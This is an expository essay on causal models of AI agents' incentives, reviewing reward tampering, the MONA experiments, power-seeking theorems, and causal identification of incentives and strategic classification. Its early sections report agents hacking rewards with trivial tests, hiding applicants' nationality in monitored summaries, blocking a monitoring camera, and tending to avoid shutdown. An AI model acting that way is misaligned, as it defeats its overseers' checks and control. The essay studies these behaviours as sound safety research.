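Designers can also change the causal structure on purpose, to remove an incentive they don't want. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to agents that can interfere with their own reward. In practice a reward function is a computer program, and a capable agent might find a way to alter it. Write S_t for the state of the environment at time t and Θ_t for the version of the program running at that time. An ordinary agent that acts at time k maximises the expected value of

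R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + …

A directed path runs from the agent's action through the next version of the program, Θ_{k+1}, to the reward. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the program. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent instead predicts future states and scores all of them with the program it has now:

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

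The program Θ_k is already in place when the agent acts, so the agent cannot influence it. Later versions no longer have an arrow to the rewards in the objective, so tampering with them can't directly raise the agent's score.

One example is a grid world in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers intend each diamond there to earn +1 per time step and each rock −1, but the reward program starts with the signs reversed. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also flip either sign itself by standing on a particular tile. An ordinary agent makes both signs positive and pushes everything into the goal area. For one rock and one diamond, it receives 2 per time step, but the intended reward is 0.

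An agent that optimises its current reward function has no reason to do that. But its program may still change, in which case its later decisions will serve a different objective. If the agent takes this into account when it plans, a longer path remains, from its action through the next version of the program to its later actions, and from there to states that it scores with the current version. The agent then has an incentive to preserve the program, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though the current program would govern all its later decisions, this path is missing too, and the agent gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or touching the tiles. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally plan in this second way, while some variants of Sarsa may plan in the first.

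Even the second agent's indifference requires certain arrows to be absent. The program must not directly affect the rest of the environment, and the reward must depend only on the state, not on later versions of the program. The first condition would fail if, for instance, other agents could read the program. The agent might then alter it to convince them that it will cooperate.

### The same feedback with a shorter horizon

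In the closest experimental counterpart to the two schools, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025, *MONA*) trained a language model to solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote tests for the program and received a reward if the tests were valid and correct. It then wrote the program and received a reward for passing those tests. Because correct tests can still be far too easy, the model could make the second step easier by writing easy tests in the first.

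Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step on its own reward and the rewards that follow. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) trains each step only on its own reward. An overseer can still encourage planning by adding to that reward a judgement of how useful the step will be later, as long as the judgement doesn't depend on what actually happens later. Farquhar and colleagues use the influence diagrams to prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on the states and rewards of the current step and all later ones, while a MONA agent has one only on those of the current step. They add that the content recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is a special case of their method.

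In the programming experiment, both methods used the same rewards for each step. The ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests and earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better programs.

A second experiment asked the model to decide on loan applications. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model first had to rewrite the application without the nationality, in a step that was monitored, and then decide from the rewritten text. Under ordinary training, it learned to hide the nationality in its tone. For example, it described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the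 applications to change only the nationality. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not, and the MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

In a third environment, a simple grid world, the researchers varied the horizon directly. A camera monitored a hole, and the task ended as soon as the camera detected the agent pushing in a box. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward for both boxes. With a horizon of one step, it pushed in a single box as intended.

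A further loan experiment shows that a short horizon alone does not stop the agent from learning to smuggle nationality into its summaries. The researchers kept the horizon at one step but replaced the overseer's judgement with an actual result. A frozen copy of the model read the rewritten application and made the loan decision, and the first step received the reward for that decision. The agent again learned to smuggle in nationality. This fits the causal explanation, because the change restored a path from the summary through the loan decision to the reward for writing the summary. However, the experiment changed the reward, so it isn't a comparison under equal feedback.

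MONA doesn't prevent misbehaviour that earns reward within a single step. The programming model could still write a program that just looks up the expected answers, and an agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. The method may also reduce performance, because an agent can't learn good strategies whose merits the overseer doesn't foresee. The theorem is about what training rewards, so it doesn't show whether trained systems pursue reward at all.

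Each step received the same reward under both methods, but the total that each decision maximised differed between them. A critic could call that total the reward function and conclude that MONA changes the objective, not the environment. The same objection applies to current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues themselves describe as a change to the utility function. It doesn't apply to the two schools, because the system maximises the same score in both.

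### Conclusions from the environment alone

The examples so far hold the reward fixed and vary the causal structure. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead fix an environment and ask what optimal agents would do there under most reward functions.

An agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three places, in any of which it can stay forever. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so it goes wherever the reward is highest. Suppose the four possible final states, shutdown and the three places, have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in six of the 24 possible orders, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18.

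Turner and colleagues define "most" in their theorems by starting from any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal compared with another if at least as many of these reassignments make it optimal as make the alternative optimal. They prove that this holds if the action's later options include a relabelled copy of the alternative's and the two actions lead to separate parts of the environment. For agents that maximise average reward, they also prove that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown when other lasting states are available. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is optimal under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

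They define the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the best total reward attainable from s and the average runs over a range of reward functions. In plain words, power is how well an agent could do from that state on average, not counting the reward for already being there. More power doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. In one small environment in the paper, with rewards drawn at random, an action leads to a state with power 3/4 instead of 2/3, yet it is optimal only a third of the time.

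The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that observes the state fully, and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely meet these conditions and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a later paper by Turner and Tadepalli, relaxes the optimality assumption and covers a range of decision-makers, including some that act randomly and some that learn from their environment.

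In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects to drawing conclusions about real systems from results about "most reward functions", because the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers. People choose reward functions for a purpose, so the share of reassignments that favour an action need not be close to the chance that a real system will take it. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

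*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that an agent which values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, because it maximises the values it has, whatever it would do if they were rearranged. The article proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the example above, Dreamland could supply nine of the twelve final states, so the highest reward would lie there for three quarters of the assignments. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would then choose Dreamland. If they would, the danger is easy to remove. If they would instead treat its nine states as no different from being switched off, then the number of states does not reliably predict their behaviour.

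The theorems show that one can infer a tendency across many reward functions from the environment alone. That tendency may not hold for a particular agent, so an agent's incentives depend on both its reward function and its environment.

### What transition probabilities add

A reinforcement learning researcher might object that nobody proposes to work from the reward function alone. A Markov decision process also includes the transition function, and one can compute the optimal policy from the two together, so a causal diagram seems to add nothing.

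The first half of this objection is correct. In the second school, the transition function specifies that writing questions leads to an untaught pupil and an easy test. The reward function assigns that outcome 90, and the best decision follows from the two together. But the reward function is still not enough on its own. The transition function specifies what would happen if the agent acted differently, which is causal knowledge, so anyone who asks for it has already accepted version 1.

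It is less clear whether the two functions together also determine the incentives. A Markov decision process usually treats the state as a single variable. Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard Markov decision process doesn't show whether an agent is tampering with its reward function, because nothing in the model marks one part of the state as the reward function. The modeller can split the state into parts, such as the pupil's knowledge and the difficulty of the test, but the probabilities of the combined outcomes may still not show how the parts affect one another within a step. These effects matter because an instrumental control incentive depends on what would happen if one part changed while the decision stayed the same. The objection therefore fails if two environments can have identical outcomes under every policy but different incentives.

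## Is it enough to know the reward and the outcome of every policy?

Two environments can have identical outcomes under every policy and still give an agent different incentives. In an appendix to *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of influence diagrams. Each diagram has three or four variables, few enough to check by hand. Each pair needs a small correction before it proves everything they intended it to.

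### Clicks that depend on opinions

The simpler pair has a decision D, which is 0 or 1, and a variable X that copies it, so X = D. In one diagram the utility is X + D. In the other it is 2D, and X has no effect on it. In both diagrams, choosing 0 gives X = 0 and a utility of 0, and choosing 1 gives X = 1 and a utility of 2. Choosing at random with the same probabilities therefore gives the same mix of these outcomes in both.

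In the content recommender example, let D = 1 stand for polarising posts and D = 0 for calm ones, and X = 1 for a user with extreme opinions and X = 0 for a moderate one. Polarising posts always make the user extreme, and calm posts never do. The recommender's reward is the number of clicks. On platform A, a polarising post gets one click by itself, and an extreme user adds another. On platform B, a polarising post gets two clicks regardless of the user's opinions.

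| | Clicks on platform A (X + D) | Clicks on platform B (2D) |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts, moderate user | 0 | 0 |
| Polarising posts, extreme user | 2 | 2 |
| Polarising posts, moderate user | 1 | 2 |

The definition of an instrumental control incentive depends on the situation in the last row, which no policy produces. In that situation, we keep the polarising posts but give the user the opinions that calm posts would have produced. Clicks fall from 2 to 1 on platform A and stay at 2 on platform B, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions only on platform A. It makes users just as extreme on platform B, but as a side effect.

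Everitt and colleagues write the difference between the diagrams into the utility, which is X + D in one and 2D in the other. A critic could reply that anyone who knew the reward function could therefore tell the diagrams apart. If we treat clicks as a separate variable, both platforms have the same reward function, the number of clicks, and differ only in what causes people to click. The pair then proves version 3, that the reward function and the outcomes of every policy are not enough to infer the agent's incentives.

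According to the appendix, X also has value of control in the environment where X affects utility. Whether this is right depends on the values X can take. If X can only be 0 or 1, the best policy already makes it 1, and a recommender that could set opinions directly would still get 2 clicks. If users could also become fanatical (X = 2), direct control would raise the total to 3 on platform A and leave it at 2 on platform B.

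The ambiguity remains even if X doesn't copy D perfectly. Noise produces a few moderate users who saw polarising posts, but they don't reveal which platform we are looking at. Suppose that polarising posts make nine in ten users extreme, calm posts make one in ten extreme, and the number of clicks is still X + D. Polarising posts now get 1.9 clicks on average. They would get only 1.1 if users had the opinions that calm posts would have given them, so the incentive is still present.

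On a hypothetical platform C, users click before their opinions change. A polarising post gets two clicks from nine users in ten and one click from the rest. A calm post gets one click from one user in ten and none from the rest. Users who make the extra click, meaning the second on a polarising post or the first on a calm one, become extreme because of what they read after clicking. Under every policy, platform C produces exactly the same records as the noisy platform A. But opinions don't affect clicks on platform C, so the recommender has no incentive to control opinions.

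Every environment of this shape has such a twin, because we can split the probabilities of opinions X and clicks C in either order:

P(X, C | D) = P(X | D) × P(C | X, D) = P(C | D) × P(X | C, D).

The middle expression corresponds to equations in which opinions affect clicks, and the right expression to equations in which clicks affect opinions. Someone who knows that the opinions changed before the clicks can rule out platform C, but that is already causal knowledge. Knowing the order also does not rule out a third explanation, in which an unrecorded trait of the users influences both their opinions and their clicks.

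### Homes and schools

In the other pair, X and Y are always equal, and each value is equally likely. Y causes X in one diagram, and X causes Y in the other. The agent sees X before it decides.

In the grade predictor example, let X be the student's school and Y the neighbourhood, each numbered 0 or 1. In a town with strict catchment areas, children must attend the school in their neighbourhood. In a town with free choice, families choose a school and then move to its neighbourhood. In both towns, everyone in neighbourhood 1 attends school 1 and everyone in neighbourhood 0 attends school 0. For simplicity, suppose that everyone at school 1 passes and everyone at school 0 fails.

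The utility in the appendix is X + D, as before. With this utility, the agent should choose 1 whatever it sees, so its decision never responds to anything. The graph in which Y causes X admits a response incentive for Y, but this particular model doesn't have one. To produce it, we can change the utility to

[D = X] + X,

where the bracket is worth 1 if the decision matches X and 0 if it doesn't. In the illustration, the predictor scores 1 for a correct prediction and another 1 if the student passes. The only optimal policy is to predict a pass for school 1 and a fail for school 0.

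| | Catchment town | Free-choice town |
|---|---|---|
| Best expected utility | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Best expected utility if everyone's neighbourhood is set to 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Would a different neighbourhood have changed a student's prediction? | yes | no |
| Value of observing the school | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neighbourhood has value of control and a response incentive in the catchment town, but it has neither in the free-choice town. The utility is the same function of the same variables in both towns, so comparing them proves version 3, and the proof doesn't depend on what we count as part of the reward function.

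This difference in response incentives is also a difference in counterfactual fairness. Even with complete records of what every possible predictor would do in a town and what would happen to every student, an auditor could not tell whether the best predictor treats students unfairly because of where they live.

### What a decision-maker can afford to ignore

Decision analysts would accept either diagram in each pair as a sound basis for a decision. Shachter and Heckerman (2016) write in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* that causality was long "taboo" in decision analysis. When they introduced it, they defined it in terms of the decisions someone has to make.

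They begin with unresponsiveness. A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, it would take the same value whatever the decision was. It is unresponsive in worlds limited by Y if the decision cannot change it without also changing Y. An influence diagram is causal in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- Every variable with no directed path from the decision is unresponsive to the decision.
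- If every directed path from the decision to a variable includes a member of the set Y, the variable is unresponsive to the decision in worlds limited by Y.

For instance, a doctor assigns a treatment, and the patient may or may not take the drug and may or may not recover. The assignment affects recovery only through the drug, so recovery is unresponsive to the assignment in worlds limited by whether the patient takes the drug.

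Both conditions restrict only what happens when the decision changes. The diagram for platform B, which has no arrow from opinions to clicks, therefore also qualifies as a causal diagram of platform A. It correctly shows that the posts affect both variables, and changing the posts could not reveal that an arrow is missing. In the two towns, the prediction affects neither the home nor the school, so the arrow between them can point either way.

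Knowing the reward and the outcome of every policy is enough to choose well, because the best choice depends only on the expected utility of each available policy. Heckerman and Shachter (2013) present this as an advantage in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, which dates from 1995. Suppose a patient's genes are correlated both with taking a drug and with recovering. If doctors can't change the genes, they have little reason to find out whether the genes cause the recovery. The question becomes important once gene therapy is an option, and a diagram of the decision must then show what the therapy would change.

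The theory of incentives relies on Pearl's models, which are more demanding. Heckerman and Shachter explain in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* that Pearl posits an intervention for every variable, while their own definition doesn't require one. We can see the difference by adding to platform B's diagram an imaginary decision that sets the user's opinions directly. No path leads from this decision to the clicks, so according to the diagram the clicks shouldn't respond to it. On platform A they would, so the diagram no longer qualifies as a causal diagram of platform A.

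Heckerman and Shachter are willing to consider decisions that nobody can carry out, such as changing a person's genes before any therapy exists, when somebody wants to know their effects. So the meaning of causation is not in dispute here. The agent can make its own choice without knowing such effects, but an analyst of incentives always wants to know them, because three of the four incentive concepts involve setting or changing X itself.

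The term "causal influence diagram" can be confusing because Heckerman (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, whose text goes back to 1994, already used it for a diagram that is causal in the weaker sense. Heckerman and Shachter also defined a stricter type, the canonical form, which moves all uncertainty about the decision's effects into variables that the decision cannot affect. In the medical example, one such variable records whether the patient is someone who would follow the doctor's recommendation, defy it, take the drug regardless or refuse it regardless. This makes it possible to work out what would have happened to the same patient under a different recommendation. But the canonical form isn't enough for analysing incentives either, because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, both diagrams in their first pair are in canonical form.

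### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Both pairs are examples of a general limit on causal inference. Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with an invented disease. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to it. With a certain drug, every resistant patient survives and everyone else dies. Without the drug, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have.

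| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of the patients who took the drug survived? | 74%, against 32% of those who didn't take it |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everybody had to take it? | 25%, against 40% if nobody took it |
| Counterfactual | Of the patients who survived without the drug, what share would have survived with it? | 11% |

The drug looks beneficial at the level of association because the doctors give it mainly to patients it helps. A randomized experiment would reveal the second pair of figures. No experiment could directly measure the last figure, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

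Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every structural causal model, there is another model that matches it on everything at one level but differs from it on something at a higher level. The exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a suitable distribution has zero probability of being one. The theorem makes precise the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out". Neither more data from the lower level nor more computing power will settle the questions at the higher level on which such models differ.

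The outcomes of every policy belong to the level of intervention, but they cover interventions only on the decision variable. They therefore provide much more information than a joint distribution, but much less than the full level, which also covers interventions on the other variables.

Version 3 does not follow from the theorem alone. The theorem guarantees only that some question at the higher level has different answers in different models, and that question need not be about an incentive. Whether an incentive exists is often a yes-or-no question, and the answer may be the same in two models with different exact probabilities. The theorem also covers models with hidden common causes, while the theory of incentives assumes that the noise in each equation is independent of the noise in the others. So the small examples are still needed, and they also let us locate each of the four concepts.

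### The causal knowledge that each incentive needs

Value of information is the exception among the four. Suppose we know what would happen under each policy of the form "always choose d". If O stands for the agent's other observations, the best expected utility it could reach by also seeing X is

Σ P(x, o) × max over d of E[U | do(D = d), X = x, O = o],

where the sum runs over all combinations of x and o. Leaving X out of the formula gives the best it can do without X, and the difference between the two is the value of information. Every term comes from the records of those policies. We do have to know that the decision cannot affect X, since the concept applies only to such variables, and we need the effect of the decision on utility. But we don't need to know what causes X or what X causes.

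Mr Jones's lawn is another example. If the forecast caused the weather and the joint probabilities stayed the same, seeing the forecast would still be worth 0.3 to him. But he would no longer have a response incentive for the weather, because changing the weather would not change the forecast. Knowing the outcome of every policy is therefore enough to determine the value of information. Records of a single policy that tried every decision at random in every situation would also be enough, because they would be the results of an experiment on the decision.

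Value of control requires more, because it involves changing X. Shachter and Heckerman describe it as the most that a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control a variable. They also discuss an alternative from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, the value of revelation, which measures how much better off someone would be if they merely observed that the variable had its most desirable value. For neighbourhood, the value of revelation is 0.5 in both towns, whichever way the arrow points, because learning that a student lives in neighbourhood 1 always means that the student will pass. The value of control does depend on the arrow's direction, and is 0.5 in the catchment town and zero in the free-choice town.

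If the noise terms are independent, we can calculate the value of control from experiments on all the variables, as long as we also know the inputs to X, because the agent's new equation for X may use them.

Identifying a response incentive can require counterfactual knowledge. An example from Heckerman and Shachter, which they use for a different purpose, shows why. Someone bets on the toss of a fair coin. The opposite bet would always have reversed whether they won or lost, but the chance of winning is 50% either way. The result is therefore responsive to the bet even though it is statistically independent of it.

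Suppose an agent sees whether the person won and is rewarded for reporting the result correctly. Its only optimal policy is to report what it sees. A different bet would have changed the result and therefore the report, so the bet has a response incentive. In a rigged game, a lottery picks the winner regardless of the bet. The chance of winning is again 50% and the agent again reports what it sees, but the bet has no response incentive. If the only recorded variables are the bet, the result, the report and the reward, no experiment on them can distinguish the two games, because changing the bet in the fair game changes each individual report but not the proportion of each report.

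Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, draw a similar distinction between two standards of fairness. Demographic parity requires equal average predictions across groups, such as men and women. Counterfactual fairness requires that each individual's prediction would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. If the bet were a protected attribute, the agent in the fair game would satisfy demographic parity but violate counterfactual fairness in every case.

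In easier cases, an experiment can reveal a response incentive. In the catchment town, moving everyone to neighbourhood 1 would raise the share of predicted passes from 50% to 100%, which could happen only if some predictions changed. And if the agent observes X directly, and X affects none of its other observations, we can tell from the policy alone how the agent responds to X.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses a nested counterfactual, which Bareinboim and colleagues also place at the level of counterfactuals.

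### When independent noise helps

Independent noise often allows us to calculate a nested counterfactual from experiments. The noisy version of platform A is a case in point. We want the expected clicks if the posts are polarising but the user has the opinions that calm posts would have produced. If the noise that affects a user's opinions is independent of the noise that affects their clicks, this is

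Σ P(X = x | do(D = 0)) × E[C | do(D = 1, X = x)].

In one experiment, users see calm posts, and nine in ten end up with moderate opinions while the tenth ends up with extreme ones. In another, users see polarising posts and the experimenter sets their opinions independently. Moderate users then give 1 click and extreme users give 2. Weighting these clicks by the proportions from the first experiment gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, the figure used earlier.

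Without independence, the formula can fail. The users who would have become extreme under calm posts might also click unusually often, and neither experiment would show that they were the same people. In *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen therefore separate the effects that researchers can calculate under Pearl's assumption of independent errors from those they can calculate under the statistician James Robins's weaker model. The effects that rely on Pearl's assumption require a more general formula.

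Even independent noise is not enough if the decision affects a third variable that influences X and also influences the utility by a path that bypasses X. Suppose that half of a platform's users are cheerful and half are gloomy, that their opinions follow their mood, and that they make one click if their opinions fit their mood. Polarising posts earn one more click. In one version, posts have no effect on mood. In another, polarising posts reverse everybody's mood and calm posts don't change it. Half of the users are cheerful in both versions, whichever posts they see, and every experiment on posts, moods, opinions and clicks gives the same results for both.

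In both versions, the best policy is to show polarising posts, which gets 2 clicks. To check for an instrumental control incentive, we give users the opinions that calm posts would have produced. In the first version, posts don't affect mood, so the clicks stay at 2. In the second, polarising posts have reversed the mood, so the opinions no longer fit it and the clicks fall to 1. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinions only in the second version, even though the noise is independent in both and no experiment on these variables can tell the two versions apart.

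Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, describe the three levels as requiring progressively more detailed information. The four incentive concepts fall into the same order:

| Concept | Highest level it can require | Do the outcomes of every policy settle it? | Do experiments on every recorded variable settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | intervention on the decision | yes | yes |
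| Value of control | intervention on X | no | yes, given the inputs to X and independent noise |
| Response incentive | counterfactual | no | not always |
| Instrumental control incentive | nested counterfactual | no | not always, even with independent noise |

Version 3 is therefore false for value of information and true for the other three. A stronger version is true for response incentives and instrumental control incentives, because even the results of every possible experiment on the recorded variables may not be enough to infer them.

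### Does a difference that no policy reveals matter?

The recommender shows polarising posts on both platform A and platform B, it gets 2 clicks on each, and users become equally extreme on both. If we can predict everything the system will do and everything that will happen as a result, a practical reader may see no point in asking whether it really has an incentive to change people's opinions.

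This is correct as long as nobody changes the system, which is essentially why Heckerman and Shachter let decision-makers ignore some causal questions. But people usually analyse incentives because they are thinking of changing the system. Suppose the designers first subtract 1.5 clicks from the recommender's reward for every polarising post. Calm posts still score 0 and polarising posts now score 0.5, so the recommender behaves as before. The designers then run a campaign that keeps users moderate whatever they see.

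| Score for polarising posts (calm posts always score 0) | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 2 | 2 |
| With the charge of 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With the charge and the campaign | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The recommender switches to calm posts on platform A and keeps showing polarising ones on platform B. The designers would get the same results if they left the users alone and rewarded the clicks that a moderate user would have made, again minus the charge. They could not have predicted which result to expect from complete records of every policy under the original design.

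New capabilities can also reveal the difference between the platforms. If the company gave the recommender a tool that could turn users into fanatics, using it would gain the recommender a third click on platform A but nothing on platform B. In the two towns, a housing programme that moved every family to neighbourhood 1 would make every student pass in the catchment town, but half would still fail in the free-choice town.

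Some redesigns don't require the missing knowledge, though. The designers could subtract 3 from the reward for every user who becomes extreme. Polarising posts would then score −1 on both platforms, and the recommender would choose calm ones. The designers could predict this from the original records, because the new reward depends only on outcomes already in those records. But to reward the clicks that a moderate user would have made, they need to know how opinions affect clicks.

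Even a difference that is invisible under every policy could be visible to a researcher who changed some users' opinions by other means and counted their clicks. But it is hard to change only their opinions. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of making a person wealthy by handing over a large sum of money and mentioning that it is stolen. For most people, this would affect their happiness directly as well as through their wealth. So we need to know something about the causes of happiness before we can tell whether the experiment isolates the effect of wealth.

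The objection is strongest for the fair bet and the rigged lottery, which no experiment on the recorded variables can tell apart. Some scholars doubt that questions at this level have any meaning, and Bareinboim and colleagues cite the statistician Philip Dawid as one of them. But redesigning the games can distinguish even these two. If the person sees how the coin landed before betting, they will win every time in the fair game but still only half the time in the lottery.

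## Has it been proved that designing incentives requires causal knowledge?

It has been proved for one kind of design problem, in which people change their behaviour because a classifier is judging them. Miller and colleagues proved that anyone who could always find a rule that makes people improve, and always tell when no such rule exists, could also work out which way the arrows in a causal graph point. Everitt and colleagues cite this theorem to support a claim about inferring the incentives of agents in general, which is a different problem.

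### Two explanations for the same data

A classifier is a rule that turns a person's features into a decision or a score. In Miller and colleagues' main example, a software company uses one to screen job applicants. One feature is how much an applicant has contributed to open-source projects, but the company mainly cares about skill. Contributing may make people more skilled, or skilled people may contribute more.

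Write X for contributions and Y for skill, and measure both on a scale with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Suppose their correlation is 0.6. Two sets of equations produce exactly these data, where U and V are independent standard normal noise:

- Contributions cause skill: X = U and Y = 0.6X + 0.8V
- Skill causes contributions: Y = V and X = 0.6Y + 0.8U

The company announces that it will score applicants by their contributions. An applicant can add an amount a to their contributions, which lowers their payoff by a²/2, so everyone maximises x + a − a²/2 by choosing a = 1. This raises everyone's skill by 0.6 if contributions cause skill, but leaves it unchanged if skill causes contributions. The company can't tell from its records of past applicants which result to expect, because they fit both explanations equally well.

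### Improvement and gaming

Strategic classification is the study of how people adapt to classifiers. One part of the field assumes that people who change their features are only trying to fool the classifier (Podimata, 2025, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*). That assumption fits someone who opens extra credit accounts to raise a credit score, but not someone who pays off old debts and so becomes more likely to repay a loan. Another branch, causal strategic classification, allows for both kinds of change.

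Miller and colleagues gave the distinction a formal definition. A person with features x who faces the classifier f chooses the change a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x),

where c is the cost of the change. The label Y is the quality that the decision-maker cares about, such as skill. The improvement that f incentivises is

I(f) = E[Y after people adapt to f] − E[Y].

The classifier incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. For the company's new rule, I(f) is 0.6 if contributions cause skill and 0 if skill causes contributions.

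The applicants' average skill after adaptation is a counterfactual, because it is how skilled the same applicants would have been, on average, with different features. Miller and colleagues compare improvement to the effect of a medical treatment on the patients who received it, with exposure to the classifier as the treatment.

Because I(f) is an average, a classifier can incentivise improvement overall while some people game it. The paper also defines improvement for people with particular features. Oddly, a classifier that nobody responds to counts as incentivising gaming, because its I(f) is zero.

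The good incentives problem is to find a classifier with I(f) above zero, given the cost function and the joint distribution of the features and the label, or to report failure if none exists. People need only respond well enough to always get at least some fixed fraction of the best net benefit available to them.

### Orienting a graph one arrow at a time

The theorem starts with the skeleton of a causal graph, which shows which variables are joined by an arrow but not the arrow's direction. It also assumes an oracle, a black box that correctly solves every good incentives problem. If all the variables have limited ranges and one further assumption holds, calling the oracle once per arrow is enough to determine every arrow's direction.

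The proof turns each arrow into a small design problem. For the arrow between contributions and skill, the steps are:

1. Treat skill as the label and all other variables as features.
2. Add a copy of the contributions feature, to keep a record of each person's original contributions.
3. Choose a cost function that makes it free to change contributions and ruinously expensive to change anything else. Because the variables have limited ranges, no score can be higher than some number B, and a charge of 2B is more than any score could repay.
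4. Ask the oracle for a classifier that raises average skill.

Suppose that skill causes contributions. Contributions can't also affect skill, even indirectly, because the graph would then contain a loop. Since people will change only their contributions, no classifier can produce any improvement, and the oracle must report failure.

Now suppose that contributions cause skill. Under the further assumption, each person can be given a target level of contributions, based on their features, such that average skill would rise if everybody moved to their target. Consider a classifier that gives 1 to people who are at their target and 0 to everyone else. Moving to the target is free, and every other choice has a payoff of zero or less, so even people whose responses are only approximately optimal will move there. So a suitable classifier exists, and the oracle must return one. In both cases, the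 oracle's answer shows the direction of the arrow.

The copied feature is included because a person's target may depend on their original contributions, which they have just changed. In Miller and colleagues' model, the classifier's input is the old features plus the person's direct changes, so the copy keeps the old value.

In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the classifier could use a simple target and pass only people whose contributions are exactly 2. This would raise average skill from 0 to 1.2 if contributions cause skill. Normally distributed variables have no upper limit, but if a pass is worth 1 and a fail is worth 0, a penalty of 2 for changing any other feature has the same effect as 2B in the proof.

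The oracle's answers become more valuable with a third variable. Suppose the graph also has an arrow between skill and the score on a coding test. Three of the possible graphs imply the same pattern of correlations, in which contributions and test scores are related but become independent once we know a person's skill. If all the relationships are linear with normal noise, the three graphs can produce exactly the same data. Two calls to the oracle, both with skill as the label, tell them apart:

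| Graph | Can a rule raise skill through contributions? | Can a rule raise skill through the test score? |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions → skill → test score | yes | no |
| Contributions ← skill ← test score | no | yes |
| Contributions ← skill → test score | no | no |

If both arrows pointed into skill, both answers would be yes. Contributions and test scores would also be independent of each other, so the data would already have revealed the graph.

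### When the assumption fails

The further assumption is that, for every arrow V → W, some way of setting V, possibly depending on the other variables, raises the average of W. Miller and colleagues prove that this holds for a large family called additive noise models, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. The proof requires that every combination of values is possible and that the only independences in the data are the ones the graph implies. In the two-variable case, if X causes Y, the function that links them can't be constant, because X and Y would then be independent. So some values of X give a higher average Y than others, and people can choose the best one.

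The assumption fails if Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and has a mean of zero. For example, let X be the size of a bet, let ε be +1 or −1 depending on a fair coin toss, and let Y be the winnings. A larger bet leads to larger wins and losses, so X affects Y. But the average winnings are zero whatever the size of the bet, so no classifier can raise the average by getting people to change their bets. The oracle therefore reports failure, just as it would if Y caused X.

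This limits the theorem less than it may seem to, because where nobody can design good incentives, there is no such ability from which to infer causal knowledge. Miller and colleagues add that the theorem is easy to adapt to graphs in which only some of the arrows satisfy the assumption.

### Why costs matter as well as causes

So far the cost function has been given. Several earlier papers assumed that it is what Miller and colleagues call outcome-monotonic, meaning that a change costs more the more it would raise a person's expected label, and costs nothing if it wouldn't raise it. Constructing such a function from data also requires causal knowledge. If people can change only their contributions, the function must be zero everywhere when skill causes contributions, and positive somewhere when contributions cause skill. So a method that always constructs the function correctly would again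 determine the direction of one causal arrow at a time.

Even a single function of this kind can reveal which features cause skill. Suppose skill is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and the company has ten features, only some of which cause skill. For each feature, we look up the cost of raising it by one unit and the cost of lowering it by one unit. The feature increases skill if raising it costs something, reduces skill if lowering it costs something, and isn't a cause if both are free. Classifying all ten features this way takes twenty lookups.

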